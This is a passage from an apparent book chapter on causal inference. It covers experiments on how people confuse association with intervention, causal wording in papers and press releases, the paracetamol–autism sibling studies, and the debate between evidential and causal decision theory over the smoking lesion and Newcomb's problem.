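Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave this problem to 238 students at the University of Texas. Among students who read it with the wording "A causes B", 79% answered that A would still have occurred. Only 36% gave that answer when the wording was "if A then B". The causal wording apparently led most students to mentally cut the arrow from A to B, which is the graph surgery behind do(B).

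The wording of the question also matters. Another 78 students, at Brown University, read that every rocketship has a component A that makes a component B operate. When asked to suppose that B "were not operating", 68% said that A would still operate, compared with 89% when asked to suppose that B "were prevented from operating". "Not operating" is ambiguous, since B may have stopped because A did. The students who said that A would stop may therefore have read the question as one about observation and answered it correctly.

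These problems involve certainties, but Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, used probabilities and gave participants only observational data. In one experiment, 48 students at the University of Göttingen read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half learned that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan (a common cause), and half learned that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan (a chain). Everyone then studied the same list of 20 animals. Xanthan was high in 8 of the 10 animals with high sonin and in 2 of the 10 with normal sonin.

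The students then predicted how many of 20 new chimpanzees would have high xanthan. In two questions a doctor had only measured the animals' sonin, and in the other two the doctor had raised or lowered it with an injection.

| What happened to sonin | Common cause: correct answer | Common cause: students' average | Chain: correct answer | Chain: students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds it high | 16 | 14.8 | 16 | 13.7 |
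| Doctor finds it normal | 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Doctor raises it | 10 | 9.0 | 16 | 14.0 |
| Doctor lowers it | 10 | 6.3 | 4 | 3.1 |

In the common-cause group, students expected 11.5 more animals with high xanthan when the doctor found high sonin than when the doctor found normal sonin. They expected a difference of only 2.7 between raising and lowering sonin by injection, and the correct difference is zero. They discarded about three-quarters of the association, although no animal on their list had received an injection. In the chain group, where sonin does affect xanthan, students correctly kept the whole association.

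The standard deviation of the common-cause group's answers about raising sonin was almost 6 animals on a scale of 20, so many individual students were far from the correct 10. The group did worse when the doctor lowered sonin than when the doctor raised it. In a similar experiment with five substances, some participants said that lowering one substance below its normal level might lower the others too.

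Preschool children can do a simple version of this reasoning. Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, built a toy with two interlocking gears that both turned when someone flipped a switch. One gear might drive the other, each might turn by itself, or neither might turn without the other. The experimenter removed each gear in turn and flipped the switch. The children, aged between three and a half and five and a half, then picked the picture that showed how the toy worked. In each of three groups, totalling 54 children, 55% to 60% chose correctly on both of two trials, while guessing would give 11%. Children who saw the same gears but not the switch did no better than chance.

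When 16 other children saw the picture first and predicted what each gear would do by itself, they did better than chance on three of the four structures, but only two children got all four right. Older children have done less well in other experiments. Five- to seven-year-olds can identify whether a device has a common-cause or a chain structure and then give answers about interventions that contradict the structure they identified.

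Unlike the students with the chimpanzees, the children with the gears watched someone intervene. Adults also learn causes better from interventions. In four experiments in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people worked out a causal chain either by watching events or by producing them, and those who intervened chose the right structure more often. One reason is timing, since someone who has just acted can take whatever changes next as the result. Observers don't have this cue, and Lagnado and Sloman had found earlier, in *Learning Causal Structure* (2002), that observers systematically chose the wrong structure.

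### Working back from an association

People usually learn of associations without a diagram of what causes what. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied how people judge conditional probabilities in such cases, in a 1977 technical report, *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, and a 1980 book chapter. For the report, they asked 175 people which is more probable, that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are equal, because each is the share of mother-daughter pairs in which both have blue eyes, divided by the share of people with blue eyes in either generation. Only 35 people said the probabilities were equal, while 106 said the first was higher. In a question about heights, 111 of 150 people were more confident about predicting a son's height from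 his father's than the reverse.

Another problem concerned Peter, who might install a burglar alarm before the end of next year and whose house might be burgled in that time. Tversky and Kahneman asked 68 people whether an alarm is more probable given a burglary or given no burglary, and whether a burglary is more probable given an alarm or given no alarm. Fifty-six said that an alarm is more probable given a burglary and that a burglary is less probable given an alarm.

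These answers contradict each other. If alarms are more common among burgled houses than among others, burglaries must be more common among houses with alarms than among others, since both mean that the two occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose 1,000 houses start the year without alarms. During the year, 100 are burgled, and 50 of those households then buy an alarm, as do 90 of the other 900. No house is burgled once it has an alarm. At the end of the year, 50 of the 140 houses with alarms have had a burglary (36%), compared with 50 of the 860 without (6%). P(burglary | alarm) is therefore about six times P(burglary | no alarm), even though the alarms work perfectly.

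The two popular answers are compatible, however, if they are read as statements about interventions. A burglary would lead Peter to buy an alarm, and an alarm would keep burglars away. Asked for P(burglary | alarm), most people apparently answered with P(burglary | do(alarm)). Tversky and Kahneman describe the error differently, saying that people give too much weight to what evidence implies about its consequences, compared with what it implies about its causes.

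People do not always read a conditional probability as a causal effect. When psychologists ask adults how probable it is that congestion will get worse if car ownership increases, there is little sign that the answers depend on what would happen if ownership did not increase. People seem most likely to confuse the two when a question brings a familiar causal story to mind.

Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke (2015), in *Causal Inference from Descriptions of Experimental and Non-Experimental Research*, tested whether people pay attention to how researchers obtained an association. In three experiments, participants read a short description of a study, for example on video games and aggressive behaviour in the playground, and picked the conclusions that followed. Some read that the researchers had assigned children to play, and others that the researchers had only surveyed them. Across the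 scenarios, 63% of people drew a causal conclusion from the non-experimental version, about as many as from the experimental one. They also more often inferred causes in the expected direction. For example, more people concluded that games cause aggression than that aggression leads children to play games.

*The Other Crisis in Psychology* (Quillette, 2019), a psychologist's account of this research, describes a similar scenario about self-esteem and school performance. Participants with more education were just as likely as those with less to draw the unwarranted conclusion.

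Some of these participants may have been reporting what they already believed about video games rather than what they thought the study showed. That does less to explain why the rates were equal for the two designs, because a reader who cared about the difference between a survey and an experiment would have treated the experiment as stronger evidence. In 2020, Cindy Xiong and colleagues found similar rates when they told an online sample that students who eat breakfast more often have higher grades. Between 67% and 76% agreed that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often, compared with 85% who agreed with a statement of the correlation alone.

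Training helps, but not much. Ninety-seven third- and fourth-year psychology students at an American university, all of whom had taken statistics, read that 84% of top earners had taken an advanced algebra course at school. Twenty states had made the course compulsory because of this finding. Two-thirds of the students found it convincing, and 63% thought the states had made a good decision. The students then worked through a ten-minute worksheet on other explanations, such as that students heading for college take algebra anyway.

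| Measure | Before the worksheet | Right after it | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who gave more than one good reason to doubt a causal claim | 31% | 47% | about the same |
| Average number of kinds of causal diagram drawn for an association (out of 4) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Students who rated correlational studies as supporting a causal claim | 48% | about the same | 37% |

After the worksheet, more than a third of the students still accepted correlational evidence for a causal claim. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Every student got the worksheet, so its effect can't be separated from that of three weeks in a research methods course. Only 97 of the 240 enrolled students completed all three sessions, and they may have been the more motivated ones.

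### From the journal to the headline

Wording can suggest a causal reading even to two-year-olds. They easily learn that one event predicts another, but unlike four-year-olds, they do not try to produce the first event to get the second unless an adult describes the events in causal language.

Scientific papers often use causal language. Quillette reports that a review of 660 articles from 11 psychology journals found more than 100 words and phrases for cause and effect. Over half of the articles that used them described correlational studies. In medicine, Noah Haber and colleagues (2018) took the 50 health studies shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, along with 64 news articles about them. Reviewers judged the causal language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the studies and 48% of the news articles. Widely shared studies are a skewed sample, since people share some studies because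 they make bold claims.

In 2022, Haber and a larger group rated 1,170 articles from 18 leading medical and epidemiological journals. They judged that 52% of the abstracts implied causation moderately or strongly, and 14% did not imply it at all. In 44.5% of the articles, the recommendation implied more causation than the sentence that linked treatment and outcome. For example, a paper might report that a food "is associated with" lower mortality and then suggest that people eat more of it. That suggestion makes sense only if P(death | do(food)) is lower than P(death | do(no food)).

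A press release usually comes between a paper and its newspaper coverage. Petroc Sumner, Chris Chambers and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. A third of the releases contained a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When a release exaggerated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

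This is itself a conditional probability. Journalists may copy the release, or some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. To find out, some of the same researchers ran a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices, published in 2019 with Rachel Adams as first author. For releases in the treatment group, they suggested headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases for these releases and 52% for the others. When the researchers instead compared releases by the wording press officers actually used, the difference was much larger, at 60% against 32%.

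The 4-point difference understates the effect of careful wording, because press officers often kept their own version. The 28-point difference has the same weakness as a comparison of people who joined a wellness programme with people who did not, since a press officer who accepts a cautious headline may be working on a story that journalists would have treated cautiously anyway. News outlets picked up the cautious releases about as often as the others.

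Some outlets reprint a study's causal wording. Bellwether, an American education research organisation, gives the example of a study that set out to investigate the "impact" of residence hall architecture on students' grades, but whose design could not show a causal effect. *Inside Higher Ed* repeated the word "impact" without comment.

In four experiments, Adams and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate or rank headlines by how far one thing caused another. Readers treated "makes" and "increases" as the most causal and "can increase" as somewhat less so. They treated "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" as the least causal and did not consistently distinguish between them. Many readers therefore miss the logical distinction a writer makes by replacing "might cause" with "is associated with".

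Readers can infer causation even from a paper with no causal verbs if it offers a reason for its result. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports a randomised experiment in which students on an online course read about an observational study of smoking and cancer. Adding a sentence on why smoking might lead to cancer raised the share who misclassified the study as causal by about 15 percentage points. Smoking does cause cancer, so the effect might have been smaller with a different example.

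### Reading every row of a regression table

Researchers also misread their own results when they take every coefficient in a regression model for an effect, a mistake called the Table 2 fallacy. Westreich and Greenland give the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The researchers adjust for age and smoking because both affect stroke and are associated with HIV. The coefficient for HIV may then be its effect on stroke. The coefficients for age and smoking come from the same model and are presented in the same way, so they are easy to misread as effects too.

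Suppose that being ten years older directly raises the risk of stroke by 2 percentage points. It also makes people 10 points more likely to smoke, and smoking raises the risk by 10 points. The total effect of ten more years is then 3 points, 2 directly plus 1 through smoking (10% of 10 points). A model that includes smoking gives an age coefficient of 2, which is correct for the effect of age with smoking held fixed. A reader who takes it for the total effect underestimates that effect by a third.

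The smoking coefficient may also be biased. If stress leads people to smoke and also causes strokes, and nobody measured stress, the smoking coefficient includes some of the effect of stress. The HIV coefficient can still be right if stress affects HIV only through smoking.

### Banning causal words

Many medical journals, including *JAMA*, have long told authors to use causal language only for randomised trials and to report "associations" in other studies. Their reasoning is that readers already tend to infer causation, and a journal should not encourage this when the evidence is weak.

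In *The C-Word* (2018), the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán criticised the practice of avoiding causal language in observational research. He argued that most observational studies of treatments have a causal aim, since they adjust for confounders, and adjustment has no purpose if the question is only whether two things go together. Hiding that aim also makes the methods hard to criticise, because a reader can't tell whether a study adjusted for the right variables without knowing which effect it was meant to estimate. Hernán recommended that authors state the causal question in the title, introduction and methods, and then discuss how far confounding might have distorted the answer.

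Most of the evidence on wording favours Hernán. More than half of the reviewers in Haber's 2022 project thought that "association" itself implied at least some causation, so using it in place of causal language does not reliably prevent causal readings. In a more direct test, a preregistered experiment published in 2023, 142 psychology faculty, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students read about hypothetical non-experimental studies. They rated the studies as better designed when the text used statistical language than when it used openly causal language, and thought the statistically worded studies supported policy recommendations as well or better. The vague wording seems to have protected the studies from criticism without making readers more cautious about acting on them.

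These participants were researchers, and plain causal language may have prompted them to look for confounders. A newspaper reader who sees "the effect of coffee on heart disease" in a title may not do the same. The experiments on headlines suggest that lay readers respond to strong verbs. That is a reason to keep "increases" and "prevents" out of press releases about weak studies, but not a reason to avoid telling other researchers what a study was trying to estimate.

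In 2024, Issa Dahabreh and Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, who is *JAMA*'s editor in chief, proposed in the journal that observational studies could use causal language if they dealt with six questions:

1. What is the causal question?
2. What quantity would answer it?
3. What is the study design?
4. What causal assumptions does the analysis make?
5. How can the data answer the question, in principle and in practice?
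6. Is a causal interpretation tenable?

The journal did not drop its rule immediately. In September 2025, *JAMA* and *The BMJ* published TARGET, a 21-item checklist for observational studies that imitate a specific randomised trial. It requires authors to describe that trial and state the assumptions behind the comparison. Neither document removes the main difficulty, which is that a study can answer all six questions carefully and still have an unmeasured confounder, though a reader can at least see where to look for one.

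### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

On 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women at a White House event not to take Tylenol, the main American brand of paracetamol (acetaminophen), because of a link with autism. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began the process of changing the drug's label. It wrote to doctors the same day that many studies had described an association, but that "a causal relationship has not been established". The association concerned P(autism | paracetamol), whereas the President's advice depended on P(autism | do(paracetamol)) being higher than P(autism | do(no paracetamol)).

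Children whose mothers used paracetamol during pregnancy are diagnosed with autism more often than other children. Viktor Ahlqvist, Brian Lee and colleagues (2024) followed nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. Their mothers' records showed paracetamol use in about 186,000 of the pregnancies, or 7.5%. By age ten, 1.53% of the exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others.

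Women take paracetamol for fever, infection, migraine and other pain, any of which might be related to autism in the child. Parents' genes might also matter. In a British cohort, mothers who carried more of the genetic variants linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were somewhat more likely to take paracetamol late in pregnancy, and children inherit those variants. After Ahlqvist and colleagues adjusted for the mothers' health and other recorded characteristics, the difference in autism risk at age ten fell from 0.20 percentage points to 0.09. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of diagnosis over time, was 1.05. Its E-value is about 1.3, so a weak unmeasured confounder could account for the remaining association.

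The researchers then compared siblings. If a woman took paracetamol in one pregnancy and not in another, her two children usually share a father and home as well as a mother. Family factors that stay constant between the pregnancies cannot explain a difference between the children, even if nobody recorded them. Among siblings, the hazard ratio for autism was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04, and the difference in risk at age ten was 0.02 percentage points. The results for ADHD and intellectual disability were also close to no effect.

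| Comparison in the Swedish data | Difference in autism by age ten |
|---|---|
| Exposed and unexposed children, unadjusted | +0.20 points |
| Adjusted for recorded characteristics | +0.09 points |
| Siblings with different exposure | +0.02 points |

In August 2025, Diddier Prada, Andrea Baccarelli and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of paracetamol and developmental disorders. Twenty-seven reported a positive association, and the team gave more weight to studies it rated as higher in quality. They concluded that the evidence was consistent with a link and advised limited use. Baccarelli had earlier served as a paid expert for families suing over the drug, and a federal judge had excluded that testimony as unreliable. The 27 positive studies are weak evidence of an effect if most of them share the same confounders, because adding more studies of that kind does not shrink the gap between the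 conditional probability and the causal effect.

The other evidence comes from biological samples. In a Boston study of 996 births, the odds of an autism diagnosis were 3.6 times as high for children with the most paracetamol in their umbilical cord blood as for those with the least. Cord blood measurements don't depend on the mother's memory, but paracetamol leaves the body within about a day, so they reflect only what she took around the time of delivery, when a difficult labour might be a reason for taking it.

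Critics of the Swedish study have a good point about its records, which show 7.5% of women taking paracetamol during pregnancy. In surveys from many countries, the figure is around half, so the records probably miss most users. If half of the Swedish women took it, about 46% of the "unexposed" children were also exposed, and the comparison would hide roughly half of any effect. Even so, a hazard ratio of 1.04, the top of the sibling interval, would correspond to a true increase of about 8%. That limit is too low, because recording errors bias sibling comparisons more. A woman who takes the drug in one pregnancy often takes it in the next, so some of the recorded differences between siblings will be false. But a Japanese study of about 217,000 children, in which some 40% of mothers had records of use, also found little or no association in sibling comparisons, and missing records are less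 of a problem there.

Infections and fevers that differ between pregnancies could also bias the sibling results, but mostly by making paracetamol look harmful, so they can't easily explain why the association disappears.

After the White House announcement, the European Medicines Agency and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists restated that women can use paracetamol in pregnancy when they need it. In January 2026, Asma Khalil and colleagues reported in a *Lancet* journal that the pooled sibling comparisons gave an odds ratio for autism of 0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.03. On this evidence, most or all of the association comes from differences between families. The data on women who take the drug daily for many weeks are more limited and can't rule out a small effect in that group.

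### When the causal reading is a reasonable first guess

Reading causes into associations is a useful habit in much of daily life. A person who flips an unfamiliar switch and sees a light come on has good reason to think that the switch controls the light. The light came on at once, and because the person chose when to flip the switch, probably nothing else caused both the flip and the light. An association between events that people only watch is weaker evidence of a cause. Quillette borrows an example from Steven Pinker of two alarm clocks, set for 6:00 and 6:15. The first always rings before the second but has no effect on it.

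The guess is also more likely to be right when more of the possible causes are real. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 possible treatments worked, and observational studies picked out 80 of these along with 90 useless ones. An association therefore raised the chance that a treatment works from 10% to 47%. If 500 of the 1,000 had worked, the same error rates would give 400 correct findings and 50 false ones, and the causal reading would be right 89% of the time. So a claim that fits well-established biology deserves more credit than one from a search through thousands of foods and diseases, even if the associations are equally strong.

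The guess that an association is causal is also more likely to be right when the association is large. Nobody could find a confounder strong enough to explain smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer. But ordinary differences between people who take something and people who don't are enough to produce a ratio of 1.05, like the one for paracetamol.

People who have learned to distrust correlations can also go too far. A Quillette article criticises how a 1995 study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley has been used. The study found that poorer parents spoke far fewer words to their young children, who later had smaller vocabularies. Many programmes have since taught parents to talk more to their infants. The article points out that children resemble their parents in verbal ability in biological families but not in adoptive ones, and argues that shared genes better explain the link.

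That is a strong reason to doubt that Hart and Risley measured a causal effect, but a weaker reason to expect the programmes to fail. Adoption studies show how much existing differences between adoptive homes matter, and those homes may all be fairly talkative. They do not show what happens when someone changes how a parent talks. Naja Ferjan Ramírez, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues tested that in 2020 by randomly assigning parents to receive coaching. The coached parents had more back-and-forth exchanges with their infants, and the infants had larger vocabularies at 18 months. The trial involved only 71 families and did not follow the children to school age, when Hart and Risley found the differences in achievement.

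## Which probability should guide a choice

A person can make some decisions well without knowing any causal effect. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) describes two policymakers. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to do a rain dance, so she needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. Umbrellas don't change the weather, so he only needs to know how likely rain is.

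For an act T, an outcome Y and a payoff π that depends on both, a small change in the act changes the payoff by

dπ/dT = ∂π/∂T + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂T)

The term ∂π/∂T is the value of the act at a given outcome, such as the value of carrying an umbrella if it rains. Computing it requires a prediction of Y. The other term is the value of changing the outcome multiplied by the act's causal effect on the outcome, ∂Y/∂T. This effect is zero for the umbrella. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂T is zero, because the dance has no value apart from any rain it causes. Both terms are nonzero for many medical treatments, since a drug can have side effects as well as an effect on the disease.

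A decision that needs only a prediction can still go wrong if the prediction conditions on the act. Suppose it rains on 60% of cloudy days and 5% of clear ones, and someone takes an umbrella only on cloudy days. Then P(rain | umbrella) is 60% and P(rain | no umbrella) is 5%, but on a cloudy day the chance of rain stays at 60% even if the person leaves the umbrella at home. The decision should use P(rain | clouds), which conditions on what the person knows before choosing.

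Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as an example. The operation relieves arthritis, but recovery takes months, so it is futile for someone who will die within the year. Among 98,090 older Americans who had it in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months afterwards. A statistical model ranked the patients by risk using 3,305 variables from their earlier insurance claims, and 24% of those in the riskiest tenth died in that period. Giving their operations to eligible patients of median risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year across the country and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone the operation for about 38,500 patients who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

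The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. But the model still relies on a causal assumption, because it learned only from patients whom surgeons had agreed to operate on. If surgeons turned other patients down for looking frail, and insurance claims do not record frailty, the replacement patients would die more often than the model predicts. The same problem arises in another of their examples, where judges decide whom to release before trial. The records show new crimes only for defendants who were released, but a judge needs to know P(crime | do(release)) for each defendant.

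### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists usually assume that a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. They disagree about which probability to use. In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, it is the probability of the outcome given the act:

Σ_y P(y | t) V(t, y)

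where V(t, y) is the value of outcome y together with act t. Causal decision theorists object that an act can be a sign of a good outcome without doing anything to produce it. In Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, the rational question about each act is what would happen if one performed it. Pearl's version replaces P(y | t) with P(y | do(t)).

The standard example is the smoking lesion, a descendant of Fisher's genetic hypothesis. Smoking in this imaginary world does not cause cancer. A lesion does, and it also makes people likely to smoke. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Cancer strikes 50% of people with the lesion and 10% of those without it, whether or not they smoke. In a population of 1,000:

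| Group | People | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Lesion, does not smoke | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| No lesion, smokes | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| No lesion, does not smoke | 640 | 64 | 10% |
| All smokers | 320 | 96 | 30% |
| All non-smokers | 680 | 84 | 12% |

If everyone smoked, or if nobody did, 180 people would have cancer, or 18%.

Suppose a woman does not know whether she has the lesion. She values the enjoyment of smoking at 10 points and cancer at −100. By the evidential calculation, smoking is worth 10 − 30 = −20 and not smoking about −12, so she should not smoke. By the causal calculation, smoking is worth 10 − 18 = −8 and not smoking −18, so she should smoke.

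Causal theorists object that by not smoking she would only be giving herself good news. Lewis (2012, first published in 1981), in *Causal decision theory*, calls this an irrational policy of managing the news. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes causal decision theory as the advice to improve the world in which you find yourself. Suppose a scan could show whether she has the lesion. If she had it, her chance of cancer would be 50% whether or not she smoked, and if she didn't, it would be 10% either way. An evidential theorist who knew the result would advise her to smoke in both cases. The evidential advice to abstain therefore depends on her not knowing whether she has the lesion, and she knows beforehand that either result would reverse it.

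Lewis's formula, which does not use do(), averages the value of an act over the hypotheses K about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, weighting each hypothesis by P(K). In the example, the hypotheses are "I have the lesion" and "I don't", with weights of 20% and 80%. The evidential calculation averages the same values but weights them by P(K | act), which for smoking gives 50% and 50%. The adjustment formula and the conditional probability differ in the same way, except that their weights are shares of a population instead of a person's beliefs.

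The theories agree about what an official should do. A ban on smoking would give no evidence about who has the lesion, so P(cancer | ban) and P(cancer | do(ban)) are both 18%, and the ban would not prevent any cancer. The theories differ only for people whose own choice may be a symptom of something they care about.

### Newcomb's problem

Most of the debate has been about a stranger case, which *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced to philosophers. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted yours. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

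| Your choice | The being expected one box | The being expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes runs as follows.

1. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and your choice cannot change that.
2. If it is there, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.
3. If it isn't there, you also get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.
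4. When one act is better in every possible state of the world, and your choice does not influence which state is the actual one, you should choose that act.
5. So you should take both boxes.

One-boxers argue differently.

1. The being is nearly always right, and you have no reason to think you are an exception.
2. So if you take one box you will almost certainly get $1 million, and if you take both you will almost certainly get $1,000.
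3. You should choose the act that gives you the best expected result, given that you choose it.
4. So you should take one box.

If the being is right 95% of the time, the evidential calculation gives expected winnings of $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for both. By that calculation, taking one box is better as long as the being is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the causal calculation, the million is there with some probability q whatever you do, so taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more for every q.

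The dispute is about step 4 of the two-box argument, which nobody accepts without some restriction on the states. For example, someone who hates injections is better off unvaccinated if they are going to catch measles, and also if they are not. That is a bad argument against the vaccine, because the vaccine affects whether they catch it. Causal theorists therefore require that the act does not influence the state, while evidential theorists require that it does not change the state's probability. In Newcomb's problem, the act does change that probability.

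In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis traces the disagreement to two kinds of conditional sentence. One-boxers rely on "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers on "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". Both can be true of the same person.

One-boxers can also argue that they end up richer. Gibbard and Harper answer that if someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and rewards it, irrational people will get rich. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, concluded that this answer shouldn't convince one-boxers. He imagined a being that announces it will leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally *by the evidential standard*. If taking one box is irrational, one-boxers get the million, which makes taking one box rational by that standard. If taking both boxes is irrational, two-boxers get the million, which makes taking both rational. If neither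 choice is irrational, the being never leaves the million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and taking one is irrational after all. Since every case leads to a contradiction, one-boxers can never knowingly face a being that rewards what they consider irrational, and they don't have to accept Gibbard and Harper's answer. Lewis called the result a standoff.

Newcomb problems can arise between ordinary people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same conflict in a prisoner's dilemma between two isolated players who are likely to act alike. Suppose each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. Confessing brings a shorter sentence whatever the other player does. But if the players are 95% likely to act alike, the expected sentence is 1.45 years for a player who stays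 silent and 4.75 years for one who confesses.

Arif Ahmed has tried to break the standoff from the evidential side. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P:

| Bet | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world causes Suzie to take Bet 2. Suppose she is sure that the past determines everything she does. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But she can't influence the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. A causal theorist who applies step 4 must therefore recommend Bet 1, which Suzie is certain to lose.

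This case is harder for causal theorists than Newcomb's problem because Suzie has no chance of beating the odds. Causal theorists could restrict step 4 to exclude cases where the agent is sure that something beyond her control has fixed her act, or they could deny that Suzie has a choice at all. Stern notes in *The Chances of Choices* that Jeffrey, in 2004, was among those who doubted that people facing Newcomb's problem make a genuine choice.

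Nozick found that people divided almost evenly on Newcomb's problem, and many on each side thought the other side silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% said they would take both boxes and 31.2% said they would take only one.

### Knowing one's own motives

Some evidential theorists have argued that their theory does not tell the woman to give up smoking. Ellery Eells and Huw Price developed versions of this "tickle defence" in the 1980s. The lesion must make people smoke somehow, presumably by giving them an urge (the "tickle"). A person who notices the urge already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it.

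Suppose 87.5% of people with the lesion feel the urge to smoke, as do 12.5% of people without it. Of those who feel the urge, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't. These figures reproduce the 80% and 20% smoking rates in the table. Among people with the urge, 64% have the lesion, so 35% get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Among people without the urge, 11% get cancer, again whether or not they smoke. The woman will know whether she feels the urge, so the evidential calculation will favour smoking by the full 10 points.

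In graph terms, the only back-door path is

smoking ← urge ← lesion → cancer

and knowing about the urge blocks it, just as knowing about the clouds made the umbrella irrelevant to the chance of rain. P(cancer | smoking, urge) is then equal to P(cancer | do(smoking), urge), and the two theories agree. Eells accordingly recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The 18% for the whole population is not the right number for the woman in either theory, once she has noticed her urge or the lack of one.

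The defence works only if the lesion affects the choice solely through something the person can notice. A lesion might instead affect how she weighs her reasons, without producing any feeling she could identify. Stern designed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the link between the prediction and the choice does not pass entirely through what the person can notice. The being predicts both which way people are inclined and whether they will follow their inclination. Even if someone knows that she is inclined to take one box, what she then does is still evidence about the million.

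The defence also cannot rely on complete self-knowledge. Lewis points out that a person who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do, so she must be uncertain about her beliefs, her desires or the standard of rationality she will follow. If she knew all three, she would already know her choice. The other act would then have probability zero, and P(outcome | act) would be undefined for it.

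The defence is therefore convincing for many ordinary decisions, in which people have a fair idea why they are tempted, but it fails for cases designed to avoid it. It also gives a reason to be careful with personal risk figures. A health survey that records who smokes but not who felt the urge will show risks of 30% and 12%, and neither applies to a reader who knows her own urges.

### Conditioning on the act or on an intervention

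In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the debate between evidential and causal decision theorists is misplaced. In their view, both sides can use Jeffrey's formula but disagree about which event to condition on. Evidential theorists condition on the act itself, while causal theorists condition on an intervention that brings the act about.

To see how this works, add a variable I to the lesion graph for an intervention that settles whether the woman smokes:

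I → smoking ← lesion → cancer

Nothing in the graph causes I. Smoking is a collider on the path from I to cancer, which blocks the path, and I is independent of the lesion. So P(cancer | I = smoke) and P(cancer | I = don't smoke) are both 18%, although P(cancer | smoke) is 30%. The first two are ordinary conditional probabilities, and Jeffrey's formula recommends smoking when it conditions on I. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, an intervention to take one box is no evidence about what the being predicted.

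On this diagnosis, the two camps disagree about a fact, namely whether a person's decision is an outside influence on her act, like a coin toss in a trial, or is produced by the same causes as everyone else's. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, observes that Glymour and Meek do not settle which of these an agent should believe, and he argues that the answer depends on the case. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem cannot be wrong, the agent's choice must match the prediction, so she cannot be intervening and should take one box. Someone who wants yellowish skin for a Halloween costume, and knows that iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, can be sure that painting her face is an intervention and is no sign of fatigue. In other cases, the agent should be unsure whether she is intervening.

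Being unsure matters a great deal when the stakes are as lopsided as Newcomb's. Let r be the probability that your choice is an intervention, and suppose the being is right 95% of the time about choices that aren't. If r does not depend on what you choose, one box is better on average by

(1 − r) × $899,000 − r × $1,000

which is positive unless r is above 99.89%. An agent who follows Glymour and Meek but allows one chance in 500 that she is as predictable as everyone else should therefore take one box.

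A two-boxer can avoid this by ignoring the possibility that she isn't intervening. Stern sets out the reasoning in *The Chances of Choices*. If a choice is genuine only when it is independent of the other causes in the graph, and standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, then she should choose as if she is intervening, however unlikely that is. This preserves the causal recommendation, but the rule then depends on a possibility she has almost no reason to believe in, given the being's record.

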